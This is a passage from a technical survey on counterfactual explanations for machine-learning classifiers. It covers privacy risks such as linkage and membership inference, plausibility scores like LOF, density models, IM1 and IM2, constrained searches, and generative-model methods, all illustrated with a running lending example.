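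Removing names does not protect people, because age, gender and city can together identify a person. Goethals calls such features quasi-identifiers and cites research from 2000 which found that postal code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of people in the United States. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the dataset. She may be looking for a particular person whom she knows to be a customer, or she may only want to prove that she can identify somebody. She can also choose the details of an application to target someone's record. To learn Fiona's salary, she could apply with Fiona's age, gender and city and a low income, and might well get Fiona's record in reply.

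Goethals and colleagues propose a defence based on $k$-anonymity, which requires every published combination of quasi-identifiers to fit at least $k$ people in the data. Their algorithm replaces exact values in the explanation with broader ones until this holds. Lisa might then learn that she would have to be between 21 and 30 and live in a certain region, instead of being 24 and living in Antwerp.

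The broader explanation may no longer be valid for everyone it covers. If the model approves people with Fiona's other features only from the age of 24, it refuses people at three of the ten ages from 21 to 30. Goethals and colleagues introduced pureness to measure this. It is the share of an explanation's value combinations that the model puts in the desired class, which is 70% here. They found that anonymising only the explanations gave better explanations than making the whole dataset $k$-anonymous first. Quality fell more for minority groups, because finding $k$ similar people in a small group takes broader categories.

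Anonymity of this kind does not always hide sensitive attributes. If all $k$ people who fit the description earn $60,000, an attacker learns Fiona's salary without knowing which of them she is. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested the idea on the output of several generators. Because the original algorithm's code was unavailable, the tests instead made each set of counterfactuals 2-anonymous. In most cases this protected sensitive attributes better but greatly reduced validity. Attacks that matched the counterfactuals against an outside dataset still often succeeded. A group of two is very small, however, and a larger $k$ should protect people better but make the explanations even vaguer.

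Editing the neighbour also gives her some protection, because the hybrid $(0.1,-1)$ reveals her income but not her spending. This protection disappears when the hybrid matches a real record, and Babaei and colleagues counted how often that happens. NICE's counterfactuals had on average 3.0 exact matches in the training data on COMPAS, 0.76 on one of the census datasets, 0.11 on the other, and practically none on HELOC. The gradient methods had practically none on any of these datasets.

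The COMPAS figure is hard to interpret as a privacy risk. COMPAS has only eight features, so many defendants share the same record, and a counterfactual that matches three people doesn't identify any of them for certain. The counts may also be slightly too low. On HELOC, the method that returns training records averaged 0.81 matches, but each of its counterfactuals should have matched at least the record it came from.

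Babaei and colleagues then tried to use the counterfactuals to work out whether a given person was in the training data. Their attack combines several earlier ones, most of which are based on finding people with unusually many counterfactuals nearby. It needs no access to the model, only the counterfactuals and 500 other records from the same population. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. Against NICE, the attack scored 61.5% on COMPAS and between 51% and 52% on the other three datasets.

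They conclude that realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable, but their figures give this only mixed support. On COMPAS, the attack did best against the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, at 69.4%, compared with 62.4% against retrieved training records. The averages are also a poor measure of the risk to people whose records a lender shows. With false positives limited to 1% of non-members, the attack still identified 4.7% of members from retrieved HELOC records, nearly five times the rate expected from guessing. In a linkage attack on a known customer like Fiona, the attacker already knows that Fiona is in the data and wants to learn her salary.

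## How can closeness to the data be scored and imposed on a search?

Unlike a real record, a constructed point may lie outside the support of the data, so a generator that constructs points needs a score for how well each candidate fits. NICE uses its autoencoder's error, and DensityFlow uses its estimated density. The same score can be used to evaluate finished counterfactuals or to restrict the search for them. Errors in the score matter more in a search, because an optimiser returns the closest point with an acceptable score, which is often a point whose fit is overestimated.

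### Distance to neighbours and Local Outlier Factor

The simplest score is the average distance from the candidate $x'$ to its $k$ nearest training points. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists several variants, such as counting only training points that share the counterfactual's class. With $k=1$, a single bad record can distort the score. A candidate at $(0,-1)$, where the lender has a faulty record, gets a distance of zero. A larger $k$ reduces this problem, but raw distance also ignores local density. A gap of 0.4 to the nearest customer is very large near the average income but fairly ordinary among the few highest earners.

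Local Outlier Factor (LOF) corrects for this because it is a ratio of local densities. Let $N_k(a)$ be the $k$ training points nearest to $a$, and let $d_k(b)$ be the distance from a training point $b$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then

$$r_k(a,b)=\max\{\|a-b\|,\,d_k(b)\},\qquad \rho_k(a)=\frac{k}{\sum_{b\in N_k(a)} r_k(a,b)},\qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(a)=\frac1k\sum_{b\in N_k(a)}\frac{\rho_k(b)}{\rho_k(a)}.$$

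Suppose four customers sit on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the candidate is at 6, and $k=2$. The candidate's neighbours are the customers at 3 and 2, whose $d_2$ values are 2 and 1. The values of $r_2$ are therefore $\max(3,2)=3$ and $\max(4,1)=4$, and the candidate's local density is $2/7$. Both neighbours have a local density of $2/3$, so the candidate's LOF is $(2/3)/(2/7)\approx 2.33$. The four customers each score 1. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change these scores.

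Authors disagree about what score makes a point an outlier. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, count any point that scores above 1 as an outlier, while Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, treat scores near 1 as normal and scores above 1.5 as suspicious. The first rule is strict, because many ordinary points in real data score slightly above 1. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, object that the score changes with dataset size.

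LOF can fail when records repeat. If more than $k$ records are identical, the distances between them are zero and their local density is infinite. Software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so any candidate near such a cluster gets a huge score. This probably explains a strange result in Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*. Their counterfactuals for the HELOC credit data had an average LOF of about 65 million, although nearly all of them passed the paper's own density test.

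An Isolation Forest cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen features and counts the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest. Outliers need few cuts. Because each cut involves only one feature, the score should be better at detecting extreme values than odd combinations of ordinary ones. In the same HELOC experiment, the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues produced points that an Isolation Forest rated as normal on average, but none passed the density test.

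### Density models

A kernel density estimate places a small bump of probability on each training point and adds the bumps up:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

Someone has to choose the width of the bumps. Suppose the lender uses round ones with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each feature. They blur the band of customers, and the typical deviation from the diagonal grows from 0.1 to

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+2(0.3)^2}\approx 0.44.$$

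The closest counterfactual, $(-0.6,-1.2)$, then appears only 1.4 deviations off the diagonal instead of six. Narrower bumps would fix this, but with many features they leave most of the space between customers empty.

A Gaussian mixture uses a few large, tilted bumps instead of many small ones: $\hat p(x)=\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$, with weights $\pi_j$, centres $\mu_j$ and covariances $\Sigma_j$. One component fits all the lender's customers well, since its covariance can describe a thin diagonal band. A curved band needs several components, and someone has to choose how many. Němeček and colleagues add that neither kernels nor Gaussian mixtures handle categorical features well.

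A normalising flow can follow more complicated shapes. It is a neural network that turns a simple random variable $z$ into a data point $x$ through a chain of invertible steps $f_1,\dots,f_K$, with $z_0=z$ and $z_k=f_k(z_{k-1})$. Running the chain backwards gives the $z$ that belongs to $x$, and the density for class $y$ follows from

$$\log \hat p(x\mid y)=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|.$$

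The second term accounts for how much each step stretches or squeezes the space. One step is enough to model the lender's deviation $e=x_2-x_1$, namely $e=0.1z$, where $z$ is standard normal. At $e=-0.6$, we get $z=-6$ and a log-density of $-18.9-\log 0.1\approx-16.6$.

The flow learns from the same records as the classifier, so the density it assigns far from those records is also an extrapolation. Densities also depend on units. Recording income in pence instead of pounds divides every density by 100, so a threshold is meaningful only relative to the densities of real examples.

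### Reconstruction error, IM1 and IM2

An autoencoder's reconstruction error, the squared distance $\|x-\mathrm{AE}(x)\|^2$ between a record and its rebuilt version, tends to be small for records like those in the training data. Suppose the lender's autoencoder has learned to move every point to the nearest point on the diagonal. It rebuilds $(-0.6,-1.2)$ as $(-0.9,-0.9)$, with an error of 0.18. It rebuilds $(6,6)$ with no error, although the density there is about as low as at $(-0.6,-1.2)$. The error measures distance from the manifold, so it can be small even where data along the manifold are rare.

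Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise built two ratios from such errors. One autoencoder, $\mathrm{AE}_q$, learns only from the target class, another, $\mathrm{AE}_p$, only from the query's class, and a third, $\mathrm{AE}$, from all the data. For a counterfactual $c$,

$$\mathrm{IM1}(c)=\frac{\|c-\mathrm{AE}_q(c)\|^2}{\|c-\mathrm{AE}_p(c)\|^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}(c)=\frac{\|\mathrm{AE}_q(c)-\mathrm{AE}(c)\|^2}{\|c\|_1+\epsilon},$$

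where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and lower values are better. IM1 is meant to show whether $c$ looks more like the target class than like the old one. For the lender it shows almost nothing, because approved and refused customers lie along the same line. If both class autoencoders move points to the diagonal, the two errors are equal, and IM1 is about 1 for $(-0.2,-0.4)$ and for the absurd $(1,2.5)$ alike.

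*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tested both ratios on images by comparing a plain gradient search, Van Looveren and Klaise's own method and a generative model whose changes looked the most realistic. On handwritten digits, the generative model had the best average on both ratios, as it should. Scores for individual images could still be misleading. An almost entirely black image, for example, got a better IM2 than a recognisable eight, presumably because there was so little in it to reconstruct. On celebrity portraits, the methods' scores barely differed, with IM1 ranging only from 0.98 to 1.03, and both ratios ranked the gradient search first and the generative model last. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that tiny changes score well because they add almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

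Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. With pixel values scaled from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, IM2 multiplied by 100 was 0.53 for Van Looveren and Klaise's method and 0.17 for the generative model. With the same images scaled from 0 to 1, the figures were 1.94 and 1.47. The generative model has the better score under either scaling, but a reader who compared its 1.47 from one paper with the other method's 0.53 from another would conclude the opposite.

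The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of image embeddings, so it can score a set of counterfactuals but not a single one. The generative model scored best on portraits but not on digits. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend combining the distance with a check by separately trained classifiers. In one version, a second classifier must assign the counterfactual to the same class as the first classifier does. It did so for 93% of the generative model's digits and 73% of the gradient search's. This check is close to a test of cross-model robustness, and it fails when both classifiers make the same mistake.

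### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose the lender accepts only counterfactuals whose spending and income differ by at most 0.2, twice the usual deviation. As a hard constraint, this gives

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad 4x'_1-2x'_2\ge 0,\quad |x'_2-x'_1|\le 0.2.$$

On the decision boundary spending is twice income, so every point there has the form $(t,2t)$ and deviates from the diagonal by $t$. The closest permitted one is $(-0.2,-0.4)$, at a distance of

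$$\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2}=1.0,$$

compared with 0.447 without the constraint. The search stops at the very edge of the permitted band, where only about one customer in twenty is as far from the diagonal.

The lender could instead add a penalty to the objective and minimise $\|x'-x\|^2+\lambda(x'_2-x'_1)^2$ over the approved points. Setting the derivative along the boundary to zero gives

$$t=-\frac{3}{5+\lambda}.$$

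With $\lambda=10$ this is $-0.2$, the same point the hard constraint gave. But for a poorer applicant at $(-2,-2)$ the solution is $t=-6/(5+\lambda)$, and the same $\lambda$ puts her counterfactual at $(-0.4,-0.8)$, four deviations off the diagonal. Because the weight trades distance against plausibility at a fixed rate, applicants furthest from approval get the least plausible advice. The hard constraint keeps both applicants' counterfactuals within two deviations of the diagonal.

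A hard constraint can also leave no solution. If the first applicant cannot change her income, she has to cut her spending to $-2$, which is 1.0 below her income, and no point satisfies all the requirements. The constrained search then returns nothing, while the penalised search returns $(-1,-2)$ without indicating that this point fails a requirement. It may be more useful for an applicant to learn that no realistic change to her spending would be enough.

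A penalty can have the same effect as a constraint. Suppose the lender penalises only the part of the deviation beyond 0.2, without squaring it or the distance. Any weight above 2 then gives the first applicant exactly $(-0.2,-0.4)$, because near that point each 0.1 of extra deviation shortens her distance by 0.2. For the poorer applicant, the weight has to exceed about 2.1. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses this idea twice. It raises the weight on reaching the decision boundary step by step, and it makes the penalty for a LOF above the threshold infinite, which turns it into a hard constraint. But an infinite penalty is the same for every candidate above the threshold, so it cannot guide a search towards better ones.

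### Convex density constraints

Artelt and Hammer impose a minimum density as a hard constraint in a form that standard solvers handle quickly. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the target class and set the threshold $\delta$ to the median density of that class's training examples. A constraint on the whole mixture would be hard to solve because the permitted region can have several separate parts. They therefore replace the sum over the $m$ components with its largest term, $\hat p(x)=\max_j \pi_j\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$. The true mixture density lies between $\hat p(x)$ and $m\hat p(x)$, so any point that satisfies the simplified constraint also satisfies the original.

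For a single component, taking logarithms turns the requirement into

$$(x'-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}(x'-\mu_j)+c_j\le-2\log\delta,$$

where $c_j$ collects the constants. The permitted points form an ellipsoid around $\mu_j$. If the classifier's condition is convex too, as with a linear model, a solver can find the closest point that meets both requirements. Since nobody knows in advance which component will give the best answer, they solve the problem once per component and keep the closest result. If no ellipsoid reaches the region with the desired class, there is no counterfactual.

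For the lender, one component fitted to the approved customers is centred near $(0.8,0.8)$. With the median threshold, the closest permitted point to the refused applicant is about $(0.09,0.08)$, which is 1.54 away. Both of the lender's rules approve this point. It is slightly further away than the real neighbour at $(0.1,0.05)$, who just misses the threshold. A median threshold excludes half of the target class's real members by definition, so it is much stricter than a rule that only excludes outliers.

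Artelt and Hammer compared counterfactuals with and without the constraint on five datasets, using summed absolute differences as the distance. With the constraint, computing a counterfactual took about 70 milliseconds instead of 30. The density, measured with a separate kernel estimate, rose in every case, but the added distance varied a lot. For a softmax regression on the Iris flowers, the median log-density rose from $-34.6$ to $-0.8$ while the distance went from 1.8 to 4.1. On house prices the distance nearly doubled, from 5.0 to 9.5, and the log-density rose only from $-39.5$ to $-38.1$. On the wine data the counterfactuals were almost ten times as far away. Most of the constrained handwritten digits looked like the requested digit, whereas most of the unconstrained ones still looked like the original. There were few examples, and nobody outside the project judged them.

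The guarantee applies only to density as measured by the model used in the constraint. Wielopolski and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets and, apparently measuring density with their own flow, found that at most 40% of its counterfactuals reached the median density. On the half-moons, whose crescents do not fit well into ellipsoids, the figure was 8%. The method also returned a counterfactual for only 60% of cases in a dataset of company audits, and for none in HELOC.

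### Searching only where there are real data

Tsiourvas and colleagues extend hard constraints to ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and once we know which are on, the network is a linear formula. They write the search as a mixed-integer programme (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers), with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. Its solution is the closest valid counterfactual.

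They then require LOF to be at most a threshold $t$. The maximum in $r_k$ is awkward to handle, so they rewrite it as linear conditions with further yes-or-no variables. With $n$ training points this takes $n(k+1)$ new variables, or 60,000 for 10,000 customers and $k=5$. DACE, a 2020 method by Kentaro Kanamori and colleagues, had already used LOF with $k=1$ in such a programme, but as a penalty and only for linear and tree-based models.

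Programmes of this size are usually too slow, so Tsiourvas and colleagues split them up. Each possible pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided region of the feature space. In their smallest illustration, two neurons divide a square into four polytopes. Only two of these contain a real example of the target class, so the search solves just two small problems. A large network has many polytopes that contain real examples, so the algorithm finds the target-class examples closest to the query and searches only the first $m$ polytopes they lie in. The neurons' states are known inside each polytope, so each search is an ordinary linear or quadratic problem, plus the LOF conditions if the user wants them.

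Skipping empty polytopes already discourages counterfactuals far from the data, but how well this works depends on the size of the polytopes. The lender's linear model has no hidden neurons, so its only polytope is the entire plane. That polytope contains many approved customers, so the search would not skip it and would still return $(-0.6,-1.2)$.

They tested networks of six layers with 50, 100 or 200 neurons each, using $m=5$ and 20 refused cases per dataset. The full programme without LOF hit its 60-second limit per case even on the smallest network, and found nothing on the larger ones. The table gives the census income results for the three network sizes in order. The share of outliers comes from a standard LOF program.

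| Method | Outliers | Average distance | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training example | 30%, 20%, 15% | 0.50, 0.57, 0.61 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Polytopes with real data | 35%, 25%, 20% | 0.36, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.7, 5.7, 14.9 |
| The same, with LOF at most 1 | 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.44, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.8, 6.0, 20.2 |
| The same, changing at most two features | 20%, 15%, 15% | 0.50, 0.54, 0.56 | 1.1, 5.1, 24.9 |

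With 20 cases, each case accounts for five percentage points, so the LOF constraint removed only two or three outliers per network. On the two credit datasets there were none to remove. Some outliers remained despite the hard constraint, possibly because the search imposed LOF with $k=1$, while the program that checked the results uses 20 neighbours by default. A point close to one isolated customer could pass the first test and fail the second. The checking program also classified up to 30% of the real training examples as outliers, which suggests that its classifications of the constructed points are not very reliable either.

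### Gradient search under a flow density

PPCEF, the method of Wielopolski and colleagues, replaces hard constraints with penalties that stop once the requirement is met. They first train a flow on the data and then keep it fixed. Starting from the query $x$, gradient descent minimises

$$d(x,x')+\lambda\Bigl[\max\bigl(0.5+\epsilon-p_d(y'\mid x'),\,0\bigr)+\max\bigl(\delta-\hat p(x'\mid y'),\,0\bigr)\Bigr].$$

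Here $p_d(y'\mid x')$ is the classifier's probability for the desired class, $\epsilon$ is a small margin, and $\delta$ is again the median density. The first bracketed term is zero when the classifier favours the desired class by the margin, and the second is zero when the density is high enough. When both are zero, only the distance matters. The search changes the features directly, unlike generators that change a flow's internal coordinates.

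The method works with any differentiable classifier and density model. However, the density term as written is almost flat wherever $\hat p$ is close to zero, so it would do little to guide the search when the query is far from the target class. Using the logarithm of the density would solve this.

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the penalties behave like constraints. On the half-moons dataset with $\lambda=1$, only 46% of the results had the desired class and 78% met the density threshold. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 increased these figures to 99% and 100%, while the average distance grew only from 0.34 to 0.35. Wielopolski and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$, and for logistic regression on all seven datasets, at least 99% of the counterfactuals met each requirement.

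With a neural network on HELOC, every result had high enough density, but 8% did not have the desired class. Wielopolski and colleagues argue that such a result may still be informative to the user and is better than no answer. The user would need to be told clearly that it does not have the desired class, since an applicant who acted on it would be refused again.

PPCEF processed the HELOC test cases for logistic regression in 12 seconds, compared with about 1,600 seconds for the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. Much of the speedup comes from processing all cases at once. PPCEF's counterfactuals were closer to the query in straight-line distance (0.23 versus 0.37) but further in the sum of absolute changes (0.90 versus 0.74).

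Stopping at a small margin keeps the counterfactuals close. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced the first penalty with the standard cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the classifier's confidence rises, the straight-line distance on HELOC rose from 0.23 to 0.54. The small margin also helps explain why so many of PPCEF's counterfactuals failed after retraining in the tests by Kostrzewa and colleagues.

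### Few changes, categories and expert rules

Plausible counterfactuals tend to change many features, because related features have to change together. S-CFE, the method of Sadiku and colleagues, allows at most $m$ features to change and penalizes low density. Each round takes a gradient step that improves class, distance and density together, then keeps the $m$ most useful changes and resets every other feature to its original value. On handwritten digits, S-CFE changed 25 of the 784 pixels, compared with 118 for an earlier density-based method. Its average LOF was slightly better, at 1.21 against 1.32, but it took 55 seconds per hundred images instead of 12.

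On house prices, S-CFE limited to a single change reached a LOF of 1.20 to 1.34, depending on the density term, against 1.31 for the convex method of Artelt and Hammer. But both methods worked on eight principal components, each mixing several original features. Changing one component can alter every fact about a house, so the single-change result is weak evidence of sparsity as a user would understand it.

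A hard limit on the number of changed features overrides the density term when the two conflict. If the lender allows only one change, the best available point is $(-0.5,-1)$, five deviations off the diagonal, whatever the weight on density. The conflict was much milder on the credit data from FICO, where Tsiourvas and colleagues cut the number of changed features from about 18 to two. The counterfactuals moved only 9 to 22% further away, and there were still no outliers.

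Němeček and colleagues put both goals into one mixed-integer programme and include categorical features. They estimate density with a sum-product network, which multiplies simple distributions of single features and then takes weighted sums of the products. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which suit a linear programme. They keep only the largest term of each weighted sum, as Artelt and Hammer do with Gaussian components. The size of the programme depends on the network rather than the number of customers, a clear advantage over LOF. But each product treats its features as independent, so describing the lender's narrow diagonal would take a sum over many small patches.

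In one example, a loan application from the German credit data, the sum-product method, LiCE, changed a single feature, whereas all the other methods that considered diversity or plausibility changed at least five. Three other methods suggested shortening the loan by a year or more, and another suggested borrowing less than a third of the original amount.

All these scores estimate plausibility from data. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) describes DANCE, which also accepts rules from experts. DANCE represents dependencies between features as a graph, with arrows from each feature to those that depend on it. Experts can fix some arrows, and the program learns the others from data. If the two conflict, the program follows the expert's rule. In its linear form, the plausibility penalty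 is the average squared gap between each feature and the value its parents in the graph predict. For the lender, this penalises the squared difference between spending and income, with the same exchange-rate problem as before. The search also rejects any candidate that breaks a hard rule, such as one that lowers someone's age.

The penalty improved plausibility by about 20% on 140 public datasets, where the program learned every graph from data. Sparsity and diversity fell, because changing one feature forces changes in the features that depend on it. Some improvement in plausibility was to be expected, because the penalty itself was the plausibility measure.

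Bobek and colleagues also tried DANCE with rules from marketing experts at an email company. The model predicted whether a campaign would do badly, and DANCE could change only the sending time and features of the subject line. For one cosmetics campaign, it suggested removing the percentages and emojis from the subject line and sending the email at 8 a.m. instead of 11. It found a counterfactual for 65% of 5,000 campaigns with a poor prediction, usually by changing one feature. It found none for the rest, at least partly because so few changes were allowed. The classifier was right about only 67% of campaigns, so a suggestion that satisfied every expert rule could still fail to get more people to open the email.

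## How do generative models keep a search near the data?

Most of the methods in the previous section let the search change each feature separately and used a penalty or constraint to keep it near the data. A generative model restricts the search to adjusting a few numbers, which a network trained on real records turns into a full set of features. If the network has learned well, its output should resemble the data.

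### Searching over codes

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a record into a code, and a decoder $g$, which turns a code $z$ back into a record. The space of possible codes is the latent space. Many counterfactual methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training also pushes the codes towards a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. As a result, codes between those of real records tend to decode to plausible records. Normalising flows also work, and they can rebuild every record exactly because they have as many latent coordinates as there are features. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a decoder but no encoder, so users have to search for the code that best reproduces a given record.

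To find a counterfactual, a program encodes the query and changes the code until the classifier gives the decoded record the desired class. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) writes each step as

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(g(z)),$$

where $f$ is the model's score for the desired class and $\eta$ is the step size. Any generative model will do, as long as its latent space has few dimensions and can represent the input accurately.

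Suppose the lender's decoder has learned $g(z)=(z,z)$. The refused applicant at $(-1,-1)$ has the code $-1$, and the score of a decoded customer is $4z-2z=2z$. The search raises $z$ to 0 and returns $(0,0)$, which is 1.414 from the applicant and is the closest approved point on the diagonal. The search needs no density score because every code decodes to a point on the diagonal.

### REVISE and C-CHVAE

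An early method of this kind is REVISE, by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. It starts from the query's code and takes gradient steps to reduce

$$\ell\bigl(f(g(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,g(z)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss for the desired class 1 and $c$ is the distance between the query $x$ and the decoded record. It stops as soon as the class changes. The objective is that of Wachter and colleagues, with the code as the variable instead of the features. The classifier has to be differentiable, which rules out decision trees.

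C-CHVAE, the autoencoder method from the retraining tests described earlier, needs only predicted classes. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) applies the idea behind Growing Spheres in the latent space. The method draws random codes from ever larger shells around the query's code until some of them decode to records of the desired class, then returns the record whose code is closest to the query's. Users don't have to specify how many pounds of income equal a change of occupation, although the autoencoder's arrangement of the codes implicitly sets such trade-offs.

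The C-CHVAE paper illustrates the benefit of keeping the search near the data with three round clusters of points and a classifier that approves every point above a certain height. For points in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres changes only one feature, moving straight up into an empty corner. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals land among real data.

C-CHVAE also gives the encoder and decoder the features that a person cannot change, such as age, as extra inputs. The decoder then produces only the other features. Suppose the applicant's spending has to stay at $-1$. Customers who spend that much have incomes of about $-1$, give or take 0.1, so a suitable decoder would produce an income of $-1+0.1z$ from the code $z$. Approval requires an income of $-0.5$, and so a code of $z=5$. The codes of 10,000 customers would reach only about 4, and C-CHVAE stops when it leaves the range of the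 training codes, so it would find no counterfactual that fits the data. A gradient search with the same decoder but no such check would return the implausible $(-0.5,-1)$.

Joshi and colleagues give an example from credit-card data. A client's largest bill in six months was 2,240 and his latest was 2,050. For a neural network, REVISE lowered the largest bill to 1,549 and raised the latest to 2,060. They point out the contradiction, that the latest bill is now larger than the maximum. The decoder had probably learned that the two amounts tend to be similar, but nothing prevented the latest bill from exceeding the largest. A method by Berk Ustun and colleagues for linear models also had a problem with this client, whose latest payment it raised from 80 to 6,010. It changed a median of two features across clients, compared with nine for REVISE.

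In the same tests, Joshi and colleagues raised the distance weight $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10 for the linear classifier. The average distance the codes moved rose about seventyfold, from 0.007 to 0.48, but the mean distance between clients and their counterfactuals stayed at about 3,607. This suggests that nearly all of that distance came from the autoencoder's errors in reconstructing the clients rather than from the search.

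### What the decoder gets wrong

Imperfect reconstruction can produce a counterfactual on its own. A customer at $(0.05,0.2)$, whose spending is 1.5 deviations above her income, has a score of $-0.2$, so the lender refuses her. If the encoder picks the nearest point on the diagonal, the decoder reconstructs her as $(0.125,0.125)$, with a score of 0.25, and her class flips before the search begins. One remedy is to compare the counterfactual with the decoded query instead of the original, but the explanation is then about a slightly different customer.

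The decoder can also change features that the classifier ignores, because they are correlated in the data with features it uses. Joshi and colleagues separated the decoder's influence from the classifier's using photographs of celebrities. They trained two classifiers to recognise hair colour, one of them on pictures in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person a woman. They then used the same VAE with each classifier to change people's hair colour. Apparent gender changed more often with the biased classifier. Since both searches used the same decoder, the difference has to come from the classifiers.

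A decoder accepts any code, including codes far from those of real records. For 99% confidence, which takes a score of 4.6, the search ends at $(2.3,2.3)$. This point is on the diagonal, unlike the end of the ordinary gradient search, but only about 1% of customers have such a high income. Further out, a neural network has to extrapolate and may leave the diagonal. The range check in C-CHVAE catches extreme codes, but it uses only the smallest and largest training codes, so it accepts a code in an empty region between two groups of customers.

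Such regions are hard to avoid because a continuous decoder turns a connected path of codes into a connected path of records. If the data form two separate groups, some codes must decode to points between them. For example, if the lender has no customers with incomes between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the search still returns $(0,0)$, in the middle of the gap. Training can narrow the range of codes that decode to the gap, but a search that stops at the decision boundary may still stop in that range.

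*Clarity* (2022) describes this problem for images, where the path from one class to another passes through unrealistic pictures. It trains a new classifier directly on the codes, and its example, a handwritten six turned into a three, has no visible artefacts. But the counterfactual then explains the new classifier, which may disagree with the one that made the decision.

Generative models can also reconstruct rare groups badly, because training minimises the average error. Suppose one customer in a thousand is retired and spends one standard deviation more than her income. The decoder $(z,z)$ reconstructs a retired customer at $(-1,0)$ as $(-0.5,-0.5)$, a different kind of customer. Her squared error is 0.5, a hundred times the usual 0.005, but the whole group adds only about 10% to the average. An autoencoder with few latent coordinates is therefore unlikely to use one to represent this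 group. The search would then start from the wrong customer and produce advice for people who are still working.

### Why latent gradients follow the data

In the lender's example the decoder has only one coordinate, so the search obviously stays on the diagonal. Dombrowski and colleagues explain why a search can stay near the data even when a flow has a latent coordinate for every feature. Let $J$ be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. For a small step size $\eta$, one gradient step in the latent space moves the decoded record by approximately

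$$\eta\,J J^{\top}\nabla f(x),$$

whereas a gradient step in the features themselves moves it by $\eta\,\nabla f(x)$. The matrix $JJ^\top$ is the only difference.

We can compute it for a flow that describes the lender's band:

$$x_1=z_1-0.05z_2,\qquad x_2=z_1+0.05z_2.$$

Here $z_1$ is the position along the diagonal and $z_2$ the deviation from it, in units of 0.1. The gradient of the score is $(4,-2)$, which we split earlier into $(1,1)$ along the diagonal and $(3,-3)$ across it. For this flow, $JJ^\top$ multiplies the part along the diagonal by 2 and the part across it by 0.005:

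$$JJ^\top(4,-2)=2\,(1,1)+0.005\,(3,-3)=(2.015,\,1.985).$$

The search now runs almost parallel to the diagonal and reaches the boundary near $(-0.01,-0.03)$. We found the same point earlier by measuring each step relative to how much customers vary in its direction, a scale the flow has learned from the data.

The general theorem assumes that all data lie within about $\delta$ of a low-dimensional manifold and that the flow fits them well, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions) below some $\epsilon<1$. More than $1-\epsilon$ of the flow's probability must then lie in the thin region that contains the data. As $\delta$ shrinks, the flow has to compress the directions across the manifold more strongly to fit that probability in, so the corresponding entries of $JJ^\top$ go to zero. For autoencoders and GANs, Dombrowski and colleagues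 need the stronger assumption that the decoder's output covers the entire data manifold, which fails if, for example, the decoder cannot reproduce retired customers.

The theorem describes a limit in which the data get thinner, and the flow has to improve as they do. A flow that always leaves a spread of 0.1 would fit a band of width 0.01 badly and break the condition on the mismatch. The theorem restricts only movement away from the manifold, so a search can still continue along the diagonal to $(6,6)$ or stop in a gap.

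One test used data on a three-dimensional helix, so the true manifold was known. Across 1,000 successful searches with each method, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for gradient steps in feature space and 0.01 for steps in the flow's latent space.

For celebrity portraits nobody knows the true manifold, so the evidence is less direct. In the blond-hair test by Dombrowski and colleagues, the pixel search changed the pictures by an average distance of 2.8 in pixels and 474 in the flow's coordinates. The latent search changed them by 19 in pixels but only 138 in the flow's coordinates. This fits the theory, but the same flow both guided the latent search and measured the latent distances. Two checks that did not use the flow also favoured the latent search. A separately trained classifier, which was right about 85% of test portraits, assigned the new label more often to the latent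 counterfactuals than to the pixel ones, and the latent counterfactuals' ten nearest neighbours in the dataset were more often blond. The IM1 score was also better for the latent search, at 0.81 against 1.14 for the pixel search and 1.16 for the originals, although it is a weak measure for portraits.

They also tried GANs, which can handle larger pictures than flows can. One GAN failed to reproduce an arm in a portrait with an unusual composition, and backgrounds often changed along with the hair. The GAN and the search for the right latent code caused these changes, but someone comparing the two pictures might well attribute them to the classifier.

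### Measuring length through the decoder

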